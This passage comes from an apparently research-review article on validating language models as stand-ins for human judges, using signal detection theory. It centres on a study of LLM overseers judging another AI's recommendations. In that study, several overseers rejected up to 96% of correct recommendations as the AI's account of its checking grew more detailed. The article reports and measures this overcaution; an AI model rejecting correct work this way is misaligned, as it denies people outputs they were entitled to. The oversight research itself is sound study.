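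Balancing right and wrong outputs therefore isn't enough when a model reader tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is predicting. People may share some of those mistakes, for example on ambiguous texts, but researchers can't assume they share as many. Poché and colleagues recommend several model readers and tasks that those readers can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

### When an account of careful checking causes false alarms

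Only one of these studies was designed around signal detection theory. In *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Zihan Chen, Lei Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models as overseers of another AI's recommendations, to see whether a detailed account of how that AI had checked its work would make the overseers too trusting.

Each of the 19 tasks involved choosing a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. The overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one. If it failed one, the reviews always included evidence of the failure. In signal detection terms, the signal is a wrong recommendation, and the overseer flags a recommendation by rejecting it.

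The researchers varied the account of the AI's checking, which they call a procedural trace, and whether the reviews were labeled with the restaurant they described. The trace had four levels: none, a four-step summary, a walk-through of each requirement, and the same walk-through with an added claim to have rechecked one requirement. Each overseer judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments.

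The overseers did not become too trusting. They rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations with no trace and 100% with the most elaborate one, and in 98% of these rejections they named the requirement that the restaurant really broke. But three of them rejected many more correct recommendations as the trace grew:

| Overseer | Correct recommendations rejected, reviews unlabelled | Correct recommendations rejected, reviews labelled |
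|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear change |

Each pair of figures compares no trace with the most elaborate trace. Across all five overseers, each step up in detail multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44.

Without labels, overseers often couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and this problem made up about 60% of the reasons they gave for false rejections. With labels, they never gave this reason, and false rejections fell sharply. The remaining false rejections still increased as the trace became more detailed. In about half of them, the overseer rejected the restaurant because the reviews didn't positively confirm one of the requirements. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because the longest trace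 caused no more false rejections than the slightly shorter one.

Qwen's confidence was not a useful sign of when it was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, its confidence averaged 94.4 when it rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one.

### Why d′ is uncertain when readers catch every error

Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the traces moved the criterion but did not affect sensitivity. The increase in false rejections is clear, but the claim about sensitivity is much less certain because the overseers caught almost every error.

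When the hit rate is close to 100%, a single miss has a large effect on d′. With unlabelled reviews, the five overseers together judged 285 wrong recommendations at each level of detail. After the log-linear correction, no misses in 285 gives a z(H) of 2.92 and one miss gives 2.56, so one different answer would change d′ by 0.36.

The reported d′ was 2.4 with no trace and 2.7 with the most elaborate one, which implies that the overseers missed four errors without a trace and none with the elaborate trace. If they had also missed four with the elaborate trace, d′ would have fallen to 1.9, and the trace would have appeared to reduce sensitivity. The researchers also estimate that a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That estimate depends on the same four misses.

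These values pool five overseers with very different criteria, which can distort d′, just as pooling human participants can. The figures published for Qwen alone imply a quite different result, with d′ falling from about 2.2 to 0.7. With the most elaborate trace and unlabelled reviews, Qwen rejected all 57 wrong recommendations and 55 of the 57 correct ones.

A reader with no ability to tell the two apart could easily produce those counts by rejecting nearly everything. A reader whose d′ was still 2.2 could too, because it would miss only about one error in 20,000. Fifty-seven trials are too few to distinguish these possibilities. The overseers' reasons are better evidence that they had found the errors, since a reader who rejected everything blindly would often name the wrong requirement.

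Harder errors would solve the problem. If overseers caught 60% to 90% of them, the experiment could detect either a loss or a gain in sensitivity. The overseers also rated their confidence in every decision, and an ROC curve drawn from those ratings might show differences that the yes-or-no answers don't.

These results don't show how people would respond to the same traces, because no people judged these items. In earlier experiments with people, such as those by Bansal and colleagues, explanations tended to have the opposite effect, making people more accepting. People in a hurry might also read the trace but skip the reviews, and so miss errors that the models caught. Even among the five models, two barely responded to the traces.

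### Checking a stand-in against people

A single measure of agreement can hide a large difference in bias. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs, half of them wrong, and flags 60 of the wrong ones and 20 of the correct ones. A model flags the same outputs, plus 20 more wrong ones and 20 more correct ones. Both are right 70% of the time and have a d′ of 1.10. They agree on 80% of the outputs, and their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.62. Zhu and colleagues treated a kappa of about 0.5 as good enough. But the model flags twice as many correct outputs as the reviewer, and its criterion is −0.29, while the reviewer's is 0.29.

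Averages can also make agreement look better than it is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that human and model ratings correlated at only 0.14 to 0.60 for individual samples of a model's behaviour, but much more strongly after averaging over many samples. People and models may also find different items difficult. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), human and model ratings of summaries correlated at 0.37 for quality but only 0.28 for how hard each summary was to judge. Researchers therefore shouldn't use a model's scores to set the difficulty of a test for people.

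A sound validation could work like this:

1. Choose explanations that differ widely, including a shuffled one and one that leaks the output. If all the explanations are equally good, nobody can check whether the model ranks them correctly.
2. Give people and models the same trials, with the same wording and the same permitted answers.
3. Use errors that neither people nor models catch nearly every time.
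4. Calculate the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c for people and for each model, with and without the explanation.
5. Ask some questions in reverse, such as "Is this output correct?" instead of "Is this output wrong?"
6. Choose the model and its instructions using one set of items, then measure the match on another.

Reversing the question distinguishes a real reluctance to flag from a tendency to give one particular answer. Dong and colleagues did this with 16 models and found that four seemed cautious mainly because they tended to answer "No". Bias can also change between versions of a model. In the same study, two Mistral releases of the same size had opposite biases, and a model's criterion on the study's questions did not reliably predict its criterion on other tests. Researchers therefore need to repeat the validation when they change the model or the task.

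The most important comparison is between the changes that the explanation causes in people and in the model. Researchers can add these terms to the probit model for all the judgments:

M × [b₄ + b₅S + b₆E + b₇(S × E)]

M is 1 for the language model and 0 for people. As before, S marks wrong outputs and E marks the presence of an explanation. b₇ is how much more the explanation raises the language model's d′ than people's, and b₆ is how much more it lowers the language model's criterion than people's. If both are close to zero, the language model responds to the explanation as people do, even if its d′ and criterion without an explanation differ from theirs.

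Showing that b₇ is close to zero requires an equivalence test. This test needs at least as many people as ruling out a gain of the same size in people alone, and running the model more often doesn't reduce that number. Repeated runs of one model are also not separate participants. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same decision in all three runs in about 99% of Chen, Zheng and colleagues' conditions.

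A proper validation therefore costs about as much as a study with people. Using the model saves money when researchers go on to test dozens of similar explanations with it. Researchers with only one explanation to test might as well use human participants.
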